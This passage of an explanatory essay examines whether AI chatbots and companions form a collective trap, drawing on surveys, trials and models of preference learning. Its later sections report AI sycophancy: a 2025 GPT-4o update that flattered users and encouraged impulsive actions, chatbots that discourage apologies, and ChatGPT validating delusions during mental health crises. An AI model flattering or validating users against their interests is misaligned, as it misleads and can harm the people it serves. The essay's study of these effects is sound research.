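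Whether a diner needs a particular company's agent would depend on technical standards. If any agent can book at any restaurant, agents will be like email, where people can choose among many providers but can hardly do without an address. If restaurants accept only one company's agent, people will depend on that company as they do on WhatsApp. The Autorité recommends open standards and warns against letting a single company control them. Open standards would give diners a choice of agents but wouldn't restore the option of booking by phone.

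Agents might also weaken some existing network effects. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that they will take over the tedious work of switching platforms, such as moving files and testing connections, and make it easier to use several platforms at once. The paper describes much less scope for automating a group's agreement to move together, and the need for that agreement keeps groups of friends on Instagram.

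Most of this had not yet happened in 2026. When the Autorité reported in July, people in France couldn't yet have an agent complete a purchase for them, and online shops got less than 5% of their traffic from AI agents. The Autorité thought that share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. The UK government also observes that most consumers have so far used AI to inform their decisions, not to act for them.

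## AI companions and the supply of human company

If a person's friends spend their evenings with AI companions, she may turn to one herself even though she would rather see her friends, much as a diner may need an AI agent once most other diners have one. This hypothesis is about how a companion affects people other than its user, which is a separate question from whether it helps or harms the user. A companion could make its user happier while her friends miss her, or make her miserable without affecting anyone else. Researchers have studied users in some detail but have hardly looked at their friends.

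### How company could run short

Suppose an evening with a friend is worth 10 to a student, an evening with a chatbot 4, and an evening alone 0. The effort of asking a friend subtracts 2. Friends who now stay in with a chatbot turn the student down, and she then spends the evening with her own chatbot.

| Share of her friends who stay in with a chatbot | Her welfare if she asks a friend | Her welfare if she goes straight to the chatbot |
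|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| Half | 5 | 4 |
| Three-quarters | 3.5 | 4 |
| All | 2 | 4 |

Before chatbots, a person who asked a friend to spend the evening together got a payoff of 8. Once more than two-thirds of her friends stay in with chatbots, asking is no longer worth the effort, so she stays in with one too. If everyone does this, each person gets 4. The chatbot then has an individual value of 4, because someone without one would spend the evening alone and get 0. But its collective value is −4, because each person got 8 before chatbots.

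People who find company tiring might be the first to stay in. Suppose an evening with a friend is worth 3 to a shy student, and an evening with a chatbot is worth 4. She used to accept invitations, but now she stays in with the chatbot. She gains 1, while the friend who invited her gets 2 instead of 8.

The argument that AI companions make human company scarce is weak because it assumes that friends who stay in with a chatbot would turn down an invitation. Most of them would still enjoy an evening out more, and they can close a chatbot at any moment without letting anyone down. If they would say yes, company is scarce only because everyone has stopped asking, and a standing Friday dinner would end the shortage. The shortage would last only if people who got used to chatbots came to want human company less or lost touch with their friends.

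In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that when someone gives time to an AI companion instead of her family and friends, those people lose company and support too, but the paper doesn't test this. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that if more of people's relationships are with AI, they may influence each other less, and may be less inclined to help because they see less of other people's suffering.

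### How many people use AI for company

Many people have tried using AI for company, but far fewer do it often. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than products designed for companionship.

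American teenagers seem to use companions more. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 national survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, in which about three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. If companions make human company scarce, we would expect to see it first in groups like this, where most of a person's friends have used one.

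About 15% of the British undergraduates in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey used AI for companionship, for advice or to combat loneliness, according to The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*. Four in ten said AI affected how lonely they felt, with good and bad effects roughly balanced. One student compared it to "having a friend close by", while another wrote "Just feel isolated."

Fizz found that among American students who use AI several times a day, 41.5% had sought personal, relationship or life advice from it and 39% had turned to it when stressed, anxious or alone. Not all of this use replaces a conversation with a friend, since 42.5% had asked AI something they weren't comfortable asking another person, and 45.2% had asked it how to reply to a message, which may help them keep in touch with people.

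### Relief that doesn't last

Talking to an AI companion seems to relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes either chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after either kind of chat, didn't change significantly after YouTube, and rose by about 5 points among people who did nothing. But each chat group had only about 50 people, and the human partner was a stranger doing paid tasks on the same website, so the result doesn't show that a companion is as good as a friend.

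In a longer study, 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes every day for a week. Their loneliness fell by about 6 points during the average session, but from one day to the next it fell no faster than among 362 people who only filled in a daily questionnaire. Most of the relief seems to have worn off before the next session.

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial at the university in which 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. The chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking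 to a Chatbot*.

A conversation between two lonely students can help both of them, so when one opens a chatbot instead of texting the other, the other may lose that benefit. But the trial didn't test whether having a chatbot makes students text each other less.

### Whether users see less of other people

So far, trials haven't found that short daily conversations with AI damage people's social lives. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either talking to the companion app Replika or playing word games. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships.

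Kirk and colleagues had participants talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied its manner from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions had no clear effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.02 standard deviations to a gain of 0.10. Everyone talked to some AI, so the trial compared warm AI with cold AI, not with no AI.

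The warmer versions increased people's intention to seek AI company in future by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. That could eventually leave them less time for friends, but intentions are only weak evidence of what people will do. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that when Guingrich and Graziano checked on their participants four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

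The evidence on heavy users is more worrying. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. By the end, people who spent more time with it were lonelier and socialized less than people who had started at similar levels but used it less.

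But participants chose how long to talk. A student whose best friend moves away in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer people, even if ChatGPT has no effect on her social life. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned only whether people used text or one of two voices, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. These assignments had small effects. For the same amount of time spent chatting, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything.

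Participants overall also socialized a little less by the end of the trial. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the change.

In a much longer study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters and other personas, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

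Intensity of chatbot use is weakly linked to time with others, which is weakly linked to well-being. People whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average were 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with others. Multiplying the two links gives a difference in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues also measured time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen or whether people with few friends had turned to chatbots. About a quarter of those who answered again had stopped using chatbots, which suggests that many people can give up a companion on their own.

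None of these trials assigned anyone to more than about 15 minutes of use a day, so they can't show whether hours of use keep people from seeing their friends. Researchers could test this by paying a random half of heavy users to stop for a month, then checking whether they spent more time with other people than the other half did.

Researchers therefore haven't shown that AI companions make people see less of each other. Even if they had, the hypothesis also requires that users' friends end up short of company and turn to AI as a result, and none of these studies followed users' friends or partners. More than 90% of the students in Fizz's poll said they would mind if a romantic partner used AI to write messages to them or make decisions about the relationship, but a partner who does this may still spend as much time with them.

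### When classmates say to ask ChatGPT

Some evidence about how AI use affects third parties comes from students who want help with coursework. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities in 2024. Thirteen said that AI now often acted as an intermediary between students who asked for help and the people they asked. One student who never used AI herself said that when she asked friends for a hint, they would send her code from ChatGPT. Another said that if you admit you're struggling, someone will probably tell you to "just ChatGPT that instead."

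Classes had also become quieter online. One student said that every class used to have a busy group on Discord, a chat app, but that hardly anyone talked there now because ChatGPT answered most questions. Another had stopped reading what her classmates asked. A student who never uses AI can't get help from a group where nobody talks, so other people's use harms her even if she isn't competing with them for marks.

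One student comes close to describing a trap. He missed the camaraderie of suffering through an assignment with a friend, but he no longer asked friends for help if ChatGPT could solve the problem. Other students benefited from the change. One who used to spend whole evenings stuck on a problem had more time for the programming he enjoyed. A chatbot also spares students the embarrassment of asking a basic question.

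This evidence comes from the memories of 17 volunteers, and Hou and colleagues call the changes anecdotal. One student thought AI had made his peers less social but had affected him "only a little bit". Students in the surveys described earlier similarly thought their peers misused AI more than they themselves did.

If student communities were weakening, students might also lose interest in their subjects. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues studied course evaluations at their large American university and found no clear sign that, after ChatGPT's release, interest fell more in courses with more unsupervised work than in other courses. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because students can be lonely and still like their subject. The comparison could also miss a loss of community across the whole university, which would affect both kinds of course.

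The same thing can happen on public forums. Programmers post far fewer questions on Stack Overflow than they did before ChatGPT. If the volunteers who answer questions stay, people with hard questions may get help sooner, because there are fewer easy ones to answer. But if the volunteers leave too, people with questions a chatbot can't answer are worse off. The share of questions that go unanswered would therefore be better evidence of harm than the number of questions.

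### People who have nobody to ask

AI companions might also increase the supply of human company. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites research in which users said companions helped them rehearse ways of coping and stay calm when dealing with other people. A shy person who practises with a chatbot might accept more invitations, which would benefit her friends as well. The trial of Replika found no overall improvement in relationships, but it lasted only three weeks and wasn't limited to shy people.

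Other users may not have been keeping anyone company before they started using an AI companion. *Intimate Strangers by Design* also cites studies in which people felt less isolated after using companions for some time, especially if they had few social contacts or were socially anxious. In the example above, a student with no friends to ask goes from 0 to 4 when she gets a chatbot, and nobody loses an evening with her. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the trial with new students, also thinks companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

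But lonely people can also be company for each other. The students who became less lonely in that trial did so by texting a stranger. Two lonely students on the same corridor might have met if neither had a chatbot, so both could be worse off for having one. A widower who can't leave his flat and has no visitors, however, is unlikely to meet anyone whether or not he has an AI companion.

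## What growth in users and willingness to pay say about benefit

By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people paid for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI's revenue had reached about $10 billion a quarter. Figures like these are good evidence that people would rather use AI than be the only ones without it, but much weaker evidence that people are better off than if nobody had it. For example, a student who relies on ChatGPT for essays but would vote to ban it counts as one weekly user, just as a widower who talks to it every evening does.

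Payment seems to be stronger evidence of benefit than free use, since someone who pays $20 a month gives up something else she could have bought. But the parents in the pricing experiments offered more when other people's children used AI, so people may be willing to pay partly to avoid falling behind. Also, only about a twelfth of users pay.

Time spent is even harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that people spend four times as long with ChatGPT as with the next largest AI app. But a good assistant should save its users time, and someone may spend an hour with a chatbot trying and failing to fix a spreadsheet.

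### What people would accept for a month without AI

Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and what she pays for it. If a product is free, the surplus is its whole value to her, which doesn't show up in sales figures.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the value of AI tools to their users by asking American adults who used AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share of people who refused at each amount. The area under that curve, up to $500, is the average value of a month's access. For example, if half of the users refused every offer up to $100 and everyone accepted anything higher, the average would be $50.

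In March 2026, the average was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying it by 115 million users and twelve months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion for 2024, when AI companies' US revenue was only about $7 billion. By July 2026 the estimate had risen to $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*

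The typical user values AI at much less than the $124.50 average. Half of the users in March 2026 would have given it up for about $11.50, and in a small survey in December 2024 the median was 52 cents. By the study's own formula, roughly 70% of the average comes from the part of the curve above $100, where fewer than three in ten users would still refuse the offer. The offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently with real money at stake. But 12% refused even $500, so capping values at that amount may make the average too low.

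This method also can't detect a loss, because someone who would pay to be rid of AI can only accept the $1.

People also place a high value on products they may be trapped in. Brynjolfsson (2025) reports a study from 2016 and 2017 with real incentives, in which the median Facebook user required $37.76 to give it up for a month, more than three times the median for AI. If researchers had asked American students on TikTok only about quitting by themselves, they would have estimated a surplus of $55 per user, although the average user would have paid to have everyone quit.

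### What the survey would find in the small model

The question about giving up AI doesn't mention other people, so a respondent will probably assume that they keep theirs. Her answer then measures individual value. In the small model's main example (b = 2, c = 4 and r = 5), each student would report a surplus of b − c + r = 3, although the collective value is b − c = −2. In a class of 30, the reported surpluses would total 90, while the class would be 60 worse off than before the chatbot existed.

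Changing r, which measures how much rank matters, changes the survey result but not the collective value. The table compares the harmful chatbot with one that costs students less learning (c = 1):

| r | Survey result if c = 4 | Collective value if c = 4 | Survey result if c = 1 | Collective value if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No users to ask | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | No users to ask | −2 | 2 | 1 |
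| 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | −2 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | −2 | 11 | 1 |

(The collective values assume that everyone uses the chatbot.) The two measures are equal only when rank doesn't matter. Both show a benefit whenever b is larger than c, but the survey overstates it if rank matters. More competition for rank raises the reported surplus without making anyone better off. The rise from $98 to $124.50 might therefore reflect better AI, as the researchers suggest, or more pressure to keep up, or both.

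A student may also not notice that she is learning less. She would then leave c out of her answer and report a surplus of 7 in the main example.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their study isn't a full welfare analysis, because it leaves out externalities and effects such as lost expertise. Others often drop this caveat when they repeat the number. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, presents it simply as "the value consumers get from generative AI". The survey took the median respondent only about three minutes, so it could have included a second question about a month in which nobody had AI, which would have addressed the problem directly.

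### How much AI use is competitive

A lentil soup recipe from a chatbot is just as useful to the person who asked for it however many other people ask. The same is true of most answers about a rash or a broken boiler. For uses like these, individual and collective value should be close, so a trap is unlikely.

Usage records give a rough idea of how common such uses are. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated classifier to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations without anyone reading them. In June 2025, 27% of messages concerned paid work, down from 47% a year earlier. Schoolwork mostly falls into the other 73%, because the classifier looked for signs of employment. About 10% of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching. Writing made up 24% of all messages and 40% of work messages, so about 13% of all messages were for writing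 outside work, including school essays.

Nobody has measured what share of these messages helps people compete. The range below depends on guesses about each category:

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Low guess: how much is competitive | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 27% | Half | All |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10% | Half | All |
| Writing outside work | 13% | A quarter | All |
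| Everything else | 50% | None | None |
| Total competitive share | | 22% | 50% |

The high guess overstates how much use at work is competitive, since a nurse who checks a dosage isn't usually trying to outdo another nurse. But the true share could still be higher than the guess, because students also look up facts for essays, and those questions fall under "everything else". Nearly half of the adults' messages came from people under 26, many of whom are presumably students.

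The data also exclude business and education plans, and users who gave their age as under 18. OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that its consumer data understate use at work and in education. So competitive use probably makes up a larger share of all AI use than of these messages.

Newer data suggest that everyday uses have not lost share. OpenAI found that the split between work and other use followed past trends in early 2026. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI* that people first came for help with writing and code, and later began asking about people, places, health and money. However, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. Using ChatGPT to produce a report is more likely to make a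 colleague's work look worse than using it to answer a question.

The value survey offers some further evidence against rivalry as the main source of AI's value. Users who looked up information or sought practical guidance valued AI more than otherwise similar people, while using it for writing made no statistically significant difference. If fear of falling behind drove the valuations, we might expect writing to matter more, since it includes essays and cover letters. Using AI for work raised the median value by about $9 a month, but that could reflect usefulness as much as competition.

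The share of messages devoted to a use also doesn't measure how much of the benefit or harm comes from it. Suppose the student in the main example also uses her chatbot for recipes and boiler repairs, which are worth 3 to her whatever anyone else does. The survey figure would now be 6, and the chatbot's overall collective value would be 1. She would rather chatbots existed than not, so a ban on them would leave her worse off, but she would gain 2 if her whole class obeyed a rule against AI-written essays.

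### Term time and holidays

If schoolwork accounts for much of AI use, use should fall when schools close. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that visits to ChatGPT's website fell during the summer of 2023. Many people attributed the drop to school holidays, but some of it may have been novelty wearing off, because Chatterji and colleagues found that the earliest users' activity declined somewhat over 2023 and didn't start growing again until late 2024.

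The amount people say they would accept to give up AI may also vary by season. The average rose from July 2025 to March 2026, then fell slightly by July 2026. Students who give up AI in July usually lose no help with homework, so they may accept less than in March. This effect is probably small, because people aged 18 to 24 made up only 12% of the March sample. The average may also have fallen because later adopters value AI less. Comparing the same month in each year is safer, and total surplus grew by 58% from July 2025 to July 2026.

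A clear fall in students' chatbot use during the holidays would show how much that use depends on school, but not whether students had been learning from the chatbot or having it write for them. It also wouldn't show that they were trapped, since university libraries are used less in August too. Comparing students marked on supervised exams with students marked on take-home work would be more informative, especially if use fell much further in the second group.

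### More users and less enthusiasm

Much of the growth in users has come from people other than young Americans, who have become less hopeful about AI while continuing to use it. Since 2023, ChatGPT's user numbers have grown fastest in Africa and Asia, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). People over 35 have also sent a growing share of messages in nearly every country. We can learn very little from growth among these groups about young Americans who resent ChatGPT.

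Even within one group, use could grow while people felt gloomy about AI, whether they were benefiting from it or caught in a trap. In the small model with r = 5, everyone uses the chatbot whether the loss from learning less is 1 or 4, so the user counts would be identical. Sentiment doesn't settle the question either, because people can benefit from AI and still worry about it, and people in a trap might be cheerful if they hadn't noticed what they were losing.

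### The case for trusting people's choices

Economists often treat people's choices as better evidence of what benefits them than what they say, and this approach suits AI chatbots well. Users know what they need a chatbot for, and most have had months to find out whether it helps. They can stop using a free one at any time, but six months after signing up, ChatGPT users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Pressure to write better essays doesn't explain why someone would start using a chatbot for unrelated tasks such as cooking.

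Keeping up with other people isn't necessarily harmful. People learned to read partly because others could, and hardly anyone wishes writing had never been invented. People give up nothing when they vote for a ban in a survey, whereas using AI takes time and sometimes money, so an economist could reasonably ask why the vote should be given more weight than the use.

The surplus estimates strengthen this defence. If we accept the survey's average of $124.50, others' use would have to harm someone without AI by more than about $1,500 a year before American users as a group were worse off. That is a large amount of harm to attribute to longer reports and a lower place in class.

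Growth in users and willingness to pay are limited as evidence of benefit because nobody can choose a world without AI. A cyclist who dopes shows that he prefers doping to losing, but not that he is glad the drug exists. The evidence is therefore convincing when people use AI for help with recipes and boilers, but much less so for essays and job applications, where people compete.

The $1,500 is also an average, and a minority of enthusiastic users pushes it up. Suppose other people's AI use harms every user by $12 a month. Half of American users value AI at less than that, so they would be in a trap, even though users on average would still be more than $110 a month ahead. Most of the trapped half might well vote for a ban, but a ban would cost the other half far more than it saved the trapped half.

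## What a system trained on usage and feedback would learn wrongly

Economists can ask people about a month in which nobody has AI, but AI developers learn much of what people want by watching what they do. Preference learning means inferring people's preferences from their choices, ratings or usage to train or steer an AI system. If AI tools are a collective trap, a system trained on usage would wrongly learn that they benefit their users, and more usage data wouldn't correct the mistake. Ratings of answers wouldn't correct it either, and they can also mislead because people sometimes like answers that are bad for them.

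### Turning choices into utilities

Preference learning often relies on a logistic model. The model gives each option a utility, a number for how much a person values it, and assumes that people usually but not always choose the option with the higher utility. If using a chatbot is better than not using it by an amount d, the model predicts that

share of people who use it = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where e is about 2.718. When d is 0, half of them use it. When d is 1, about 73% do, and when d is 3, about 95% do. A researcher can also run the formula backwards, so a usage rate of 95% implies an advantage of 3.

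The formula depends only on the difference between the two utilities. If both fall by 10, people are much worse off but make the same choices. Researchers therefore usually set the utility of going without a product to zero and use it as the baseline. *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, 2019) explains why this convention, otherwise harmless, fails when people affect each other. Going without the product can get better or worse as others take it up, so its utility is no longer a fixed baseline.

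### Two worlds with the same usage data

In the small model's main example, the ranked world, a chatbot gives each student an absolute gain of 2 (b), reduces her learning by 4 (c), and affects her rank by up to 5 (r). In an unranked world, the chatbot saves students much more time, so b is 7. They still lose 4 in learning, but nobody compares their marks, so r is 0.

| Share of others using the chatbot | Ranked world: user / non-user | Unranked world: user / non-user | Share who choose it in either world |
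|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 95% |
| Half | 0.5 / −2.5 | 3 / 0 | 95% |
| All | −2 / −5 | 3 / 0 | 95% |

A system that observed these choices would learn that the chatbot is worth 3 to each student in both worlds, which is correct as a measure of individual value. But when all the students use it, each is 2 worse off in the ranked world and 3 better off in the unranked world.

In the ranked world, classmates' use of the chatbot lowers a student's utility by 5A, where A is the share of other students who use it, whether or not she uses it herself. The 5A cancels when the system subtracts her utility without the chatbot from her utility with it, so the system can't detect the harm from her choice.

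Observing a million students instead of a thousand would only give a more precise estimate of the 3. Comparing classes with few users to classes with many wouldn't help, because 95% choose the chatbot in all of them. Changing the price wouldn't help either, because at a price worth 3, in both worlds, half of the students would buy the chatbot. A system that started with even odds on the two worlds would still have even odds after a million choices.

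Even when demand rises with other people's use, usage data don't show why. Bhattacharya and colleagues demonstrate this with the example of mosquito nets in rural Kenya. A family may be more likely to buy a net when its neighbours have nets because it wants to do what they do, or because it fears that mosquitoes kept out of the neighbours' beds will come to its own. Either motive raises demand, and sales data show only their combined effect.

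The difference matters if the government subsidizes nets for the poorest families. A family that doesn't qualify loses nothing if its neighbours were only conforming, but it may get more mosquitoes if the nets deflect them. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated the welfare effect of such a subsidy using data from a pricing experiment. The same measured response to neighbours was consistent with results ranging from a net loss to a net gain. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026) likewise warns that welfare results depend heavily on the assumed utilities, even when different assumptions predict the same choices.

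Economists can still bound the welfare effect, and the bounds narrow as demand responds less to others' use. Narrow bounds would be falsely reassuring in the ranked world, where demand doesn't respond at all to others' use but collective value is 5 lower than in the unranked world. Competition for rank harms students whether or not they use the chatbot, whereas a neighbour's net doesn't harm a family that has its own.

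Usage data are still a good guide to the value of help with recipes and boiler repairs, where it hardly matters how people rank against each other. But a system trained on these data would learn to treat usage as equally good evidence of value for essays, where rank does matter.

### Data that could separate the worlds

The logistic model could distinguish the two worlds if researchers instead asked each student to choose between a chatbot for the whole class and a chatbot for nobody. By the same formula, about 12% would choose the chatbot for the whole class in the ranked world and 95% in the unranked world. Attaching prices to the options would also show how much students cared. A student in the ranked world would pay up to 2 for nobody to have the chatbot, while one in the unranked world would need to receive 3 to accept that.

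People almost never face such a choice in ordinary life, so researchers have to create it. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) says a great advantage of asking people about hypothetical choices is that the options needn't exist yet, but cautions that people may not choose in reality as they say they would. The experiment on TikTok and Instagram reduced that problem by telling students that their answers might have real consequences.

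Researchers could also remove the chatbot from randomly chosen classes, much as in the office experiment proposed earlier. Usage data still wouldn't be enough, because 95% of the students in a class without the chatbot would want it for themselves. The researchers would have to measure what each class learned and how much time its students spent, or ask the students what they would pay to keep their class's arrangement. In the ranked world, the classes without a chatbot would be better off by 2.

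A third approach uses ordinary choices but compares places where rank matters more with places where it matters less. Suppose a college stops grading some courses on a curve, where only a fixed share of students can get an A, and makes them pass/fail. In the ranked world, use would fall from 95% to 12% if the switch removed all competition for rank, and to 62% if it removed half. In the unranked world, use would stay at 95%.

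This may be the easiest of the three to carry out, since the college needn't ban anything. But students may care less about learning in a pass-or-fail course. That would encourage them to use the chatbot, which would hide part of the effect. The courses should otherwise be alike, ideally because the college chose at random which ones to switch.

### What ratings compare

Developers also train chatbots on ratings of individual answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly.

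*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators read two possible replies and picked the more engaging one. The scoring model used the same logistic formula as above, so if annotators preferred one reply 73% of the time, its score would be about 1 higher than the other's. Meta also trained models to predict real users' behavior, such as giving a thumbs-up or sending another message within ten minutes, and used those two predictions to help select training examples.

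Chatbot users rate one answer against another. A student who writes her own essay and drops in the class ranking sees neither answer, so she has nothing to rate. Even perfect ratings would not show whether she would be better off if the chatbot didn't exist.

Ratings could also favour the more competitive of two answers. In an earlier example, each student gains 2 from a chatbot that tutors her and 3 from one that writes her essay, whatever her classmates use. By the logistic formula, 73% of students would prefer the finished essay to the tutoring. A developer who trained on those ratings would get a chatbot that writes essays, even though the class would be better off if everyone used the tutor.

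It is unclear whether real ratings favour competitive answers. A good way to find out would be to compare ratings from students marked on a curve with those from students on pass-or-fail courses.

### When people like answers that are bad for them

The students in the ranked world aren't making a mistake, because each of them is better off with the chatbot when the others have it. Ratings can also mislead when a user likes an answer that harms her own interests. She could make this mistake even if no one else had a chatbot.

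The best-known case involves sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after it finished releasing it. (This was separate from its later attempt to retire the whole model.)

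OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made its model more sycophantic. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on their response.

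The account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and what it remembered about users, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Whatever the cause, the user test failed to catch the problem, because people who tried the model gave it good marks even though OpenAI soon judged it harmful.

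Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) show the same conflict more directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong.

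Across the experiments, people who got the sycophantic replies were 10% to 28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Half of them apologized or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who got disapproving replies. Yet the people who got sycophantic replies rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality and, in two of the experiments, were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice.

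A chatbot trained on those ratings would learn to take the user's side. However, the experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the gap in ratings may come from people's dislike of being scolded. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured intentions after a single exchange. Some of the people discussing real quarrels may have been right not to apologize.

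The other person in the quarrel may lose an apology too, and can't rate the chatbot. That is an externality, but it doesn't by itself make a collective trap, because the user could stop asking a flattering chatbot for advice whatever other people did.

### Ratings of conversations with Claude

Users may notice some kinds of harm and miss others. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic.

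They then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written for them. Many of those conversations contained signs of regret.

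So ratings seem to reflect harm that users have noticed by the time they rate, but not harm they haven't noticed. Someone who still believes in a conspiracy has no reason to press thumbs-down. The comparison is fairly rough, though, because users rated whole conversations and never saw a more careful answer. People who rate may also differ from those who don't.

High ratings don't automatically lead to harmful training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers, favouring helpful, honest and harmless ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement and generated 32 answers to each. Picking the top-scoring answers barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. The scoring model was therefore better than raw thumbs-ups would have been, but it wouldn't have removed the problem.

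### What developers say they aim for

Meta made engagement the explicit goal of its AI characters. Nie and colleagues tested eight new versions on users for seven days each, and seven of them increased both the breadth of engagement, by up to 8.8%, and its depth, by up to 19.4%. Over the course of the project, the characters went from following instructions 59% of the time to 85%. Users presumably valued that, so optimizing for engagement doesn't necessarily make a product worse for them. But seven-day tests can't show whether people were later glad they had chatted more.

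OpenAI rejects time spent as a measure of success, and its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) suggests that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Students who are ranked against each other would also return every day to avoid falling behind, so return visits alone can't show whether ChatGPT leaves them better off.

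AI companies also have a commercial reason to want people to return. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI expects usage to become deeper and more persistent as its products move "from novelty to habit", which strengthens its finances. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that a change OpenAI made in 2025 raised usage but put some users at risk. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, but they do show that a rise in average usage can hide crises like these.

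### Remedies, and the error they leave in place

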